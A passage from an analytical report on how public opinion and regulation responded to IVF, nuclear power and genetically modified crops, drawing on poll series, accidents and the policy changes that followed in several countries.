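| Donating spare embryos | 1982: 45% approve, 30% disapprove, 25% undecided | 1993: 65%, 30%, 5% |
| Surrogacy | 1982 (payment not mentioned): 32%, 44%, 24% | 1993, paid: 30%, 59%, 11%; unpaid: 53%, 36%, 11% |
| Donor sperm for single women | 1993: 18% approve | 2000: 38% approve |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 1993: 7% approve | 2000: 31% approve |

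Approval of embryo donation rose by as much as the number of undecided people fell, and disapproval stayed at 30%. On paid surrogacy, undecided people seem to have moved towards disapproval. Eleven years of IVF births apparently helped Australians make up their minds without always making them more favourable. Approval of IVF itself rose by a modest nine points over twenty years, and attitudes to single and lesbian parents were probably changing for reasons unrelated to medicine.

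American opposition has probably shrunk too, though the figures again come from different questions. Stapleton, in The Conversation, compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who told the Pew Research Center in 2013 that it was morally wrong. According to Beliefnet, a 2024 Gallup poll found that 82% thought it morally acceptable and 10% thought it morally wrong. Some of the change may have come from younger generations replacing older ones. In August 1978, 71% of Americans under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over.

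### What one healthy baby settled

People were partly right to relax when Louise Brown was born healthy, but how much her health should have reassured them depends on what they had feared. The Congressional Research Service put the ordinary rate of birth defects at about 5%. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that IVF babies would have that rate or that nine in ten would be deformed. One healthy baby should have raised the probability of the ordinary rate from 50% to about 90%. If they had instead thought the ordinary rate and a doubled rate of 10% equally likely, it should have risen only to about 51%. Telling those two rates apart would have taken something like 150 births.

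Kass's milder worries were therefore still unresolved after July 1978, as were questions about health later in life. Walters cites an estimate that Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, the gynaecologist and the physiologist who developed the procedure, had lost about 200 transferred embryos before this first success. In 2002 researchers in Western Australia reported major birth defects in about 9% of IVF babies by the age of one, compared with about 4% of other babies. Later work attributed part of the gap to the parents' infertility rather than the procedure. Nobody could detect a doubled risk of that kind by looking at one baby, or at the IVF children of a few friends.

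Dow (2018), in *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, analysed more than 140 British newspaper articles from 1978 and found that the coverage told a human-interest story about a respectable working-class couple who had longed for a child, and gave little space to ethics. The Daily Mail, which had exclusive rights to the Browns' story, led this coverage. Dow argues that this framing helped to normalize IVF quickly, so critics had to break the association between the technology and an ordinary family.

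The frightening images did appear in print, usually when someone was dismissing them. *'The men who made the breakthrough'* (Dow, 2017) cites a Daily Express article in which Steptoe denies creating a "Brave New World" and one in The Sun that says he does not see himself as a modern Frankenstein. The same month, a New York court was hearing the case of Doris and John Del Zio, whose embryo a hospital doctor had removed from its incubator in 1973. The doctor's lawyers argued that the result might have been a "monster birth", but within a week Lesley Brown had a normal baby.

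British television viewers could see Louise for themselves when she was six weeks old, in a documentary with repeated shots of a plump, blue-eyed baby (Dow, 2019, *Looking into the Test Tube*). Its producer, Peter Williams, told Dow that he had wanted the public to understand IVF and so come to accept it. Dow has no data on how viewers reacted. The polls from that summer are American and the coverage in these studies is British, so they can't show how many people the press persuaded.

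Several features of IVF made it easy for people to stop fearing it. They had feared deformed babies, and anyone could see that a baby was not deformed. The worst harm would have been apparent at birth rather than after thirty years of use. The benefit went to an identifiable couple, whereas the first genetically modified foods offered shoppers no visible benefit. People who disliked IVF also did not have to use it.

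These features did much less to ease fears about where IVF would lead. In a review, Weber concludes from the history that slippery-slope arguments prove exaggerated. However, Reason magazine describes a 1972 article in which the bioethicist Willard Gaylin predicted developments including embryo selection by sex, donor eggs, paid surrogacy and human cloning, and notes that all of them except cloning have come about and won wide acceptance. So Gaylin's prediction was largely correct, but people came to mind these practices less. Whether that was complacency or moral progress depends on whether one thinks the practices are wrong. The change in attitudes may also be partly due to people's tendency to rationalize whatever is already in force.

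### Rules after acceptance

Most Australians and most Americans approved of IVF from the start, yet their governments regulated it very differently. If public calm weakens regulation, we would expect both to have regulated it little.

The state of Victoria passed the world's first law specifically on IVF in 1984, when roughly three-quarters of Australians approved of the procedure. The British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. In 1984 it recommended a licensing body and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for research. Parliament took six more years to pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created a regulator to license clinics and laboratories.

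Complacency does not explain that delay very well, because the 1980s were more contentious than 1978. *Looking into the Test Tube* dates the emergence of public fears to the embryology debates of that decade. Those debates were about research on embryos, and hardly anyone in them was still worried about deformed babies. In 1985 a bill by the politician Enoch Powell to ban such research won its first major vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but then ran out of time. Scientists and doctors had good reason to want a strict licensing law, since the alternative might have been a ban. While they waited for one, they set up a voluntary licensing body.

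The United States took a different course, for reasons that predate the birth. Federal rules from the mid-1970s required an ethics board to review IVF research before the government could fund it. The Ethics Advisory Board agreed in May 1978 to consider one application. After Louise Brown's birth, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked it to examine human IVF in general. It heard 197 witnesses at hearings in eleven cities and concluded in 1979 that such research could be ethically acceptable. No health secretary acted on the advice, and the Board ceased to exist in 1980. With no board to approve research, the funding ban continued until Congress lifted the review requirement in 1993. A few years later, Congress barred federal money for research that destroys embryos.

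That left the government with little influence. Barbara Katz, a lawyer who advised the Board, thought funding was the most practical way to regulate IVF research, partly because existing federal rules on fetal research applied only after an embryo had implanted in the womb. By refusing to fund the research, the government gave up the chance to attach conditions to the money. According to Weber's review, Henig makes the same point, that the longer a debate goes on without clear laws or public funds, the less control society has. Private clinics developed under guidelines from their own professional bodies. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring clinics to report their success rates, but it did not create a licensing authority like Britain's.

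Abortion politics explains this better than familiarity does. Stapleton traces the original funding moratorium to pressure from anti-abortion groups after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in Roe v. Wade. Public enthusiasm for IVF also did not extend to federal funding, which women opposed by 50% to 42% in a Harris poll. Gallup's 1978 commentary asserted that most Americans would approve of such funding, but its published questions did not cover this.

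### Octuplets, failed tanks and wrong embryos

In January 2009 Nadya Suleman, a Californian who already had six children, gave birth to eight babies. Her fertility doctor, Michael Kamrava, had transferred twelve embryos, although professional guidelines advised no more than two for a woman of her age. The public was furious, even though IVF had been in use for three decades. Legislators in Georgia and Missouri proposed limits on the number of embryos a doctor could transfer, but neither proposal became law. California's medical board revoked Kamrava's licence in 2011, which counts as corrective policy but stopped only one doctor. American clinics have since moved towards transferring a single embryo, mostly without being legally required to, and this weakened the case for a statute.

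On one weekend in March 2018, storage tanks failed at a hospital in the Cleveland area and a clinic in San Francisco, and thousands of frozen eggs and embryos were damaged or lost. The hospital admitted that the remote alarm on its tank had been off. Patients sued, and in 2021 a jury awarded about $15 million to five people over the San Francisco failure, most of it against the tank's manufacturer. Congress set no national standard for storage.

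Australia responded faster in 2025. In April, Monash IVF, one of the country's largest fertility companies, disclosed that a woman in Brisbane had given birth to a stranger's baby after staff transferred the wrong embryo. In June it disclosed a second mistake, at a clinic in Melbourne. The chief executive resigned, and within days health ministers ordered a rapid review of how clinics are accredited. In September they agreed to move accreditation from an industry committee to a national health-safety body. The agreement was only a promise of corrective policy, but it went further than anything Congress did after 2018.

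Australia acted faster than the United States on IVF rules, although IVF accounts for about one birth in 18 there and about one in 50 in the United States. If familiarity delayed rules, Australia should have been slower. But Australian ministers had other advantages, because several states already had IVF laws and two errors by one company within months made the fault look systematic. There is no good evidence in any of these incidents that legislators held back because the public had stopped caring.

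Wide use of IVF did affect policy in another way in Alabama. In 2020 a patient wandered into a storage room at a clinic in Mobile, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The couples who lost the embryos sued, and in February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos could count as children under its wrongful-death law. Clinics stopped treating patients. Less than three weeks later the legislature gave IVF providers immunity from such claims, which left clinics with less liability than before the accident.

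Polls that spring and summer suggest why politicians moved so fast. *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US* (Schaeffer, 2024) reports that 70% of Americans thought access to IVF was a good thing and only 8% a bad one. They were much less sure about the underlying dispute. *Most support protecting access to IVF* (AP-NORC, 2024) reports that a quarter supported a ban on destroying embryos, about a third opposed one and four in ten had no view. Alabama's legislators were protecting a treatment that voters wanted to keep, and could have done so even if every voter had thought the clinics careless.

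## Nuclear power: public fear after the plants were running

Opinion on nuclear power moved the opposite way from opinion on IVF. The first commercial reactor in the United States began supplying the grid in 1958. In the mid-1970s, when pollsters began asking about the subject regularly, Americans who wanted more plants outnumbered those who didn't by almost three to one. By May 1986, with about 100 reactors running, opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one. The two accidents in between do not seem to explain the whole change. Opposition had begun to grow before the first accident and stayed high for years after the second, although American reactors had caused no known deaths among the public.

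### Opposition before the first accident

According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, Harris polls found that supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s and by two to one in October 1978. Opinion on local plants changed more sharply. In October 1978 people opposed a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, reversing earlier Harris results. When another poll repeated the question shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the answers had hardly changed. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, also finds that most people opposed local plants before the accident.

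The spread of nuclear power may have caused some of this opposition. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes the technology as psychologically distant from most Americans until utilities began building in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasts of a thousand reactors alarmed people who had paid little attention when there were only a few. There was also bad news as the industry grew. A fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and three engineers left General Electric over safety in 1976.

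Some states acted on these worries while most Americans still supported new plants. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists five that restricted new plants between 1975 and 1978: Vermont, California, Maine, Montana and Wisconsin. California's 1976 law barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. Legislators passed it to head off a stricter ballot proposal. Voters then rejected that proposal, along with the six other restrictive proposals put to them that year. An organized minority could evidently get binding rules before a serious accident had happened and before most people were alarmed.

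### Three accidents in one poll series

On 28 March 1979, faulty equipment, poor maintenance and operators' mistakes let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. People living nearby received far less radiation than they got in a typical year from natural and medical sources. But officials contradicted one another, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. A film about a similar accident and its cover-up had opened 12 days earlier.

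On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

The longest run of answers to one question about building more plants, covering all three accidents, appears in the ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011):

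| Date of poll | Favour more plants (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61 | 22 |
| 5 April 1979 (eight days after Three Mile Island) | 52 | 42 |
| 15 April 1979 | 44 | 43 |
| 22 May 1979 | 52 | 42 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 |
| April 1983 | 27 | 65 |
| January 1985 | 26 | 67 |
| 30 April 1986 (four days after Chernobyl) | 28 | 68 |
| 19 May 1986 | 19 | 78 |
| March 1990 | 22 | 76 |
| April 2001 | 37 | 59 |
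| July 2008 | 44 | 53 |
| April 2011 (a month after Fukushima) | 33 | 64 |

The immediate reaction to Three Mile Island was short. In Harris polls, supporters of nuclear power led by 26 points before the accident, by one point soon after it, and by 19 points in August 1979. Opponents led in two polls that October and November, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, so they had regained about half of their lost lead within nine months, but the lead disappeared again by November 1980.

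Opinion had also shifted more on building plants than on safety. In October 1978, 64% told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, and 67% said so the week after the accident. The share who called them "very safe" fell by five points, and in the 2011 ABC poll people who gave that answer were much more likely to want more plants. Of those who thought plants very safe, 84% wanted more, compared with 33% of those who thought them only somewhat safe.

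The largest fall in the table, 20 points between 1980 and 1983, happened without a major accident. The table switches from Harris polls to ABC and Post polls in those years, so some of the fall is probably an artefact of the switch. Resources for the Future found that pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by varying how strongly the question assured people of safety. In the series Rosa uses, the public was ambivalent until Chernobyl, and HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* dates the first majority against new plants to 1986. If even half of the fall was real, though, support dropped as much between 1980 and 1983 as in the weeks after either accident.

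Chernobyl reduced support by about eight points in this series, less than Three Mile Island did, because support was already low. But the effect lasted much longer. Support was still only 22% in 1990, and a March 1999 poll that Rosa cites found 26% in favour of new plants and 60% against.

The National Academies conclude instead that opinion returned to ambivalence several years after each accident. They combine polls from several firms, and these results also depend on how the questions were worded. In 1994, 57% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured using nuclear energy. Many people apparently accepted the existing plants without wanting more.

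After Fukushima, support for new plants fell by 11 points in the ABC series and by 14 in a CBS series. Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues report in *Poll* that support in the CBS series was 69% in 1977, 34% in 1986, 57% in 2008 and 43% in 2011. Americans could dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure more easily than they could dismiss Fukushima. In 1986, 55% thought American plants were safer than Soviet ones, but the Pew Research Center (2011) found that only 24% thought American plants had safer designs than Japan's. Even so, Gallup (2011) reported that most people called American plants safe two weeks after 70% had said that events in Japan made them more worried about a nuclear disaster in the United States.

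### The recovery since 2016

According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 62% of Americans supported using nuclear energy in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, and support stayed ahead of opposition through 2015. Most Americans opposed it only in 2016, five years after the accident. Gallup suggests that low fuel prices had made people less interested in new sources of energy. Support reached 55% in 2023 and 61% in March 2025.

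Later polls also show growing acceptance of nuclear power. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021 and the highest figure recorded for that question. Most people still don't want a plant nearby, but tables from Gallup (2026) show that opposition to a local plant fell from 63% in 2001 to 53% in 2026.

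*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) gives a more favourable figure, with 77% in favour of using nuclear energy and 23% against. The two figures add up to 100%, so nobody appears as undecided. Bisconti's firm has long polled for the industry's trade body, and the National Academies note that only the industry's own polls have consistently shown more support than opposition, with one exception around the time of Chernobyl.

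This rise could be a late case of normalization, since no reactor has had a comparable accident since 2011. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. But people also have new reasons to want the electricity, including high prices and demand from data centres. In Bisconti's survey, 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. Respondents were more favourable than a year earlier even though they felt less well informed, so growing knowledge of the technology is unlikely to explain the change.

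### The same people before and after Fukushima

Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it, whereas all the polls above questioned different people each time.

The Swiss had lived with reactors since 1969, but this long familiarity did not prevent alarm after a distant accident in another country. Acceptance and trust fell, and people's views of the risks and benefits became more negative. People who had trusted the operators and authorities before the accident still tended to trust them more than others did afterwards, and trust strongly affected how much risk and benefit they saw. Publics with the same years of experience can therefore react quite differently depending on whether they believe the people in charge.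 The second survey took place too soon after the accident to show how long the change lasted.

*How Natural Disasters Can Affect Environmental Concerns, Risk Aversion, and Even Politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) compared yearly answers from a large German panel with similar data from Switzerland and Britain. It found that Fukushima made Germans more worried about the environment and more likely to call themselves very averse to risk. The worry fell after the government closed the oldest reactors and promised to close the rest, especially among people who lived near the oldest ones. This suggests that at least some neighbours had never been at ease with them.

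### Germany closed its reactors and Japan restarted some

Germany and Japan had both generated nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in Japan, but of the two, only Germany gave up the technology afterward.

In March 2011 the German government stopped its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident, and that summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then the public had changed its mind, and in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% called the closure wrong and 34% called it right.

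Japan had stopped all 54 of its reactors by May 2012. It created a new regulator that September and brought in stricter binding safety standards in 2013. A few reactors ran in 2012 and 2013, but none ran again until August 2015. For years after the accident, polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found more people against restarting reactors than for it. In February 2023, the paper found 51% for and 42% against, the first majority in favour since 2011.

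By early 2026 fifteen reactors had restarted. The fifteenth was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, whose operator, TEPCO, had also run Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO started the reactor in January, stopped it within about a day because of an alarm, and started it again in February. In a survey by the local prefecture a few months before the restart, 60% of residents did not think the conditions for it had been met.

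Familiarity can't explain the difference, because both countries were very familiar with nuclear power. Germany had a solution ready, since an earlier government had legislated a phase-out that Angela Merkel's government had weakened only months before the accident. It also had a strong Green party and a state election two weeks after the accident, so it had what Kingdon calls an open policy window. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and the National Academies name energy security as the reason it restarted its reactors. The same concern made Germany hesitate over its phase-out in 2022. The German decision also shows that a policy can outlast the fear that produced it, because dismantled reactors stay closed even when public support returns.

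### Why years of operation did not reassure people

*What makes risk acceptable* found that people in 2013 still dreaded nuclear power more than any other item, though it seemed less unknown than it had in 1978. They dreaded it partly because they judged it by its worst possible year. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic and colleagues asked people how many deaths a technology caused in an average year and how many times more it would cause in a disastrous one, then multiplied the two answers to estimate deaths in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The researchers concluded that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high perceived risk and its small number of deaths.

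The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening each year across 100 reactors. That averages less than two deaths per thousand years. Suppose a worried citizen instead believes that an accident killing 10,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, an average of ten deaths a year. The citizen's estimate is about 6,000 times higher, but under both estimates, ten years without such an accident are at least 99% likely. Someone who initially gave the two views equal odds should therefore still give the citizen's view a 49.7% chance of being right after those ten years. Ten years of safe operation provide almost no evidence about the accident that people fear.

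The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports a 1999 Associated Press survey, taken when no American plant had had a serious accident for twenty years. Although 60% of respondents thought plants had become safer, half still thought a serious accident likely, the same share as in 1989, and support for nuclear power had fallen from 55% to 45%.

The 3,300 figure leaves out cancer deaths years later, so it isn't directly comparable with what the public imagined. Reviewers from the American Physical Society criticized a draft of the study for counting only deaths in the first 24 hours. Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than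 radiation did. Actual deaths have been well below what many respondents expected, but a few accidents can't rule out a worse one.

Studies meant to reassure people sometimes alarmed them. The government's Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1957 that an accident at a small reactor could kill 3,400 people. In a 1964 update, it estimated that the worst accident at a larger reactor could kill 45,000. The Commission did not publish that figure and instead sent Congress a short letter. When the story came out, critics took it as proof of concealment. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that such studies made nuclear power seem exceptionally risky and that public quarrels among experts added to the uncertainty.

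Utilities and regulators gave people other reasons for distrust. From 1973 the industry argued that reactors' emergency shutdown systems had a negligible chance of failing, and the regulator delayed rules requiring extra equipment. In February 1983 the system at a New Jersey plant failed twice in four days. After Three Mile Island most people accused the plant's owner of concealing the danger. The journal article *Nuclear reactions* reports that trust in the industry reached an all-time low. Each operating incident could then look like a warning. In the early polls, between half and three-quarters of people rejected the idea that Three Mile Island was a freak occurrence, and in the Washington, D.C., area 52% thought a much worse accident at least somewhat likely. Others pointed out that nobody had been hurt and the emergency systems had worked. Dillon and Tinsley found the same ambivalence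 towards near misses in general.

British research suggests that distrust can last without any new accident. Grove-White, Kearnes and colleagues (2006) found in *Public perceptions and community issues* that much of the opposition came from concerns about waste and the industry's secrecy, and that people trusted government least as a source of information. They argue that the public had often been more realistic than officials about costs and waste. If so, fear of radiation that looks exaggerated may partly be a reasonable judgement about institutions.

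Nuclear power also had a military past. Nuclear fission was first used on the public in the bombing of Hiroshima, and in the United States one agency both made weapons and regulated reactors until 1975. The National Academies say some early opposition came from supporters of nuclear disarmament. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the policy scholar Andy Stirling said governments' reluctance to admit the military links had damaged the debate.

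In a 2019 experiment, researchers asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone saw the same data on the performance, emissions and risks of six energy sources, but only half saw the sources' names. Participants who saw the names used nuclear for about 19% of electricity, compared with about 26% for those who didn't. Both groups had the same accident figures, so the difference must come from what people associate with the name. A good operating record may do little to change those associations, even though it improves the accident figures.

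### People who live near plants

People who live near nuclear plants are the most used to them, and American surveys usually find these neighbours more favourable than the general public. In Bisconti's 2022 survey of plant neighbours, 78% said they would accept another reactor at the nearest plant, and 86% said they would accept a small modular reactor, a smaller design that could be partly factory-built. In 2026, 70% of the public said they would accept a small modular reactor at the plant nearest to them.

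The comparison seems to support the link from familiarity to lower perceived risk, but neighbours differ from other people in more ways than familiarity. Many depend on the plant for jobs or local taxes, people who fear reactors can avoid moving near one, and companies prefer to build where they meet least resistance. Asking about a new reactor on an existing site also gets more support than Gallup's question about a plant "in your area", which could mean undeveloped land. Bisconti attributes the gap with Gallup to people wanting to know the location.

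France has a similar pattern on a national scale. After the oil crisis, its government decided in 1974 to build a large nuclear programme, with almost no public debate, and reactors came to produce about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Mohorčich (2017), in *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption*, reports support of around 60% in most polls. It fell to 46% just after Chernobyl and was rising again six months later, a much faster recovery than in the United States. Mohorčich infers "a familiarity effect of some kind" from the greater hostility to nuclear power in countries without it. But France also had little coal or oil of its own and a state that could ignore local protests, and countries whose people disliked nuclear power were less likely to build it. Familiarity did not prevent alarm in France after Chernobyl, though it may have shortened it.

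### The rules that followed each accident

After Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It blamed people and institutions more than equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then tightened its requirements for operator training, emergency planning and control room design. Carter rejected Kemeny's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single head, but gave the chair more power.

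In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the results with its members. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares the policy effects of past disasters, describes how companies use these evaluations to put pressure on one another. INPO can't make law, but it counts as corrective policy because it is a new institution aimed at the cause of the accident. The accident produced no treaty. Its main international result was a program of voluntary safety reviews that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, started in 1982.

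Chernobyl sent fallout over other countries, and the Soviet government said nothing until Swedish workers had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had negotiated two binding conventions through the IAEA. One responded directly to the Soviet silence by requiring a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other set up a way to request and give help. Neither made any reactor safer, and a convention on nuclear safety came only in 1994. Nuclear operators also formed a worldwide association modelled on INPO.

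National governments acted strongly after Fukushima, even though commercial reactors had been running for more than fifty years. Besides the closures in Germany and the new regulator in Japan, the NRC issued binding orders in March 2012 that required American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan, although Fukushima had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale. This weaker international result could fit the idea that the world had grown used to nuclear accidents, but The Option Space attributes it to conditions such as cross-border harm and ready-made solutions, and doesn't attribute it to public indifference.

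### Did Three Mile Island end American reactor building?

Many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident frightened Americans out of nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue similarly in a working paper that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation. They estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by displacing fossil fuels. If that is even roughly right, fear of reactor accidents did far more harm than Three Mile Island itself.

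Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Nathan Hultman note that the last American order came in 1978 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In a later article, *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) report that 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

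Slower growth in demand for electricity explains much of this. Demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned their reactors assuming this growth would continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally kept 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates of around 20% made it extremely expensive to borrow for a plant that took years to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

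This evidence is strong for orders but weaker for plants already under construction. Most cancellations came in or after 1979, and new safety rules delayed some plants and raised their costs. The effect of public opinion is easier to trace in Oregon. Voters there had rejected a restrictive proposal in 1976, but in 1980 they banned licences for new plants until the country had a way to dispose of high-level waste. In 1982 Portland General Electric cancelled its two planned Pebble Springs reactors, and the Office of Technology Assessment says the referendum contributed to the decision. So fear probably helped stop some reactors, as the fourth link of the argument requires. But utilities had a third more capacity than they needed, so they probably would not have ordered new reactors in the early 1980s even without the accident.

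Utilities also kept finishing plants, and the number of working American reactors peaked at 112 in 1991. According to Physics Today, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985, when two-thirds of Americans opposed new plants, and closed in 2019, fifteen years before its licence was due to expire. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

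## Genetically modified crops: accepted in the United States, resisted in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached American and European shoppers at almost the same time. In 1996 American farmers planted the first large fields of soybeans and maize with added bacterial genes, which let the soybeans survive weedkiller and the maize make its own insecticide. Ships carried part of the soybean harvest to Europe that autumn. The seeds came from the same companies, and nobody has shown that the crops injured consumers in either place. Americans kept eating them, but European governments stopped approving new ones within three years. The case is close to a natural experiment, though Europe and the United States also differ in their farms, food habits and laws.

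According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, weedkiller-tolerant soybeans covered 17% of American soybean acres in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025. Insect-resistant maize rose from 8% of maize acres in 1997 to 87% in 2025. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) reports that farmers planted GM varieties of some kind on 92% of maize acres in 2026, and weedkiller-tolerant varieties on 95% of soybean acres. Six EU countries grew GM crops in 2009, on about 95,000 hectares, or 0.07% of the world's GM crop area.

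### Opinion on each side of the Atlantic

The best European figures come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) gives the percentage who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, leaving out people with no opinion:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
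| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Counting everyone, 27% of people in the EU supported GM food in 2005 and 57% opposed it. By 2010 support was 23% and opposition 61%. (The commentary beside the chart attaches the 2005 figures to 2010, apparently by mistake.)

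Support in 2010 tended to be highest in the countries that grew GM crops and lowest in those that banned them. This may be an effect of familiarity, or governments may have banned the crops because their voters already disliked them. Spain offers a better test because its farmers had grown GM maize since 1998 and planted more of it than farmers in any other EU country. Support there still fell by 31 points between 1996 and 2010, about as much as in Italy or France. However, most Spaniards do not farm, so the maize may have done little to make them familiar with the technology.

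Eurobarometer has since changed its questions. Interviewers for the 2025 survey spoke to 26,370 people in the EU between 26 March and 22 April, according to *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025) from the European Food Safety Authority, the agency that assesses food risks. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) suggests that GM food worries people less than several other food risks. Asked to choose their main concerns from the topics they had heard of, 25% picked GM ingredients, compared with 39% for pesticide residues and 33% for microplastics. Only 6% raised GM organisms or biotechnology without prompting. But someone can worry more about pesticides and still think GM food should not be encouraged, so these answers don't show that support has recovered.

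The results of American polls on GM foods depend heavily on the question. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, reports that support was as high as 73% in 1995 and that opposition rose by at most eight points over the next five years. In one series that asked about a benefit, the share of Americans who said that insect resistance would make them more likely to buy a food was 55% in 1997, 51% in 1999 and 58% in 2001. In 2001, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, a research project, asked about introducing GM foods into the food supply, and 58% of Americans were against it while 26% were in favour. By 2006 opposition had fallen to 46%, but support was still only 27%, because most of the shift was to having no opinion.

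Americans have remained doubtful about GM foods. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, 38% of Americans said GM foods were unsafe to eat and 27% said they were safe. The medians across all 20 countries were 48% unsafe and 13% safe. The United States and Europe therefore differ much more in what people eat and what the law allows than in what people say in surveys.

### Why European opposition hardened

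On 20 March 1996 British ministers told Parliament that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. Mohorčich quotes a North London woman who said of GM food later in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." The European Commission report attributes a wider crisis of confidence in the 1990s to BSE, contaminated blood and other apparent failures of regulation.

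Distrust took time to turn into opposition. In the 1996 Eurobarometer survey, conducted in October and November, more than six months after the BSE announcement, only 33% of people in Britain opposed GM food. By 1999 about half did. Over the same three years opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Whatever distrust BSE created, something after 1996 must have turned it into opposition.

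The EU approved a GM soybean for import in April 1996, but American exporters mixed it with ordinary soybeans in the first shipments and refused to separate the two. European retailers could not tell their customers which foods contained it, and Greenpeace sent boats to meet the ships in port. The EU did not require labels on foods made from this soybean until 1998. People who wanted to avoid GM food could not, which made the risk involuntary as well as new, and people tend to find both kinds of risk harder to accept.

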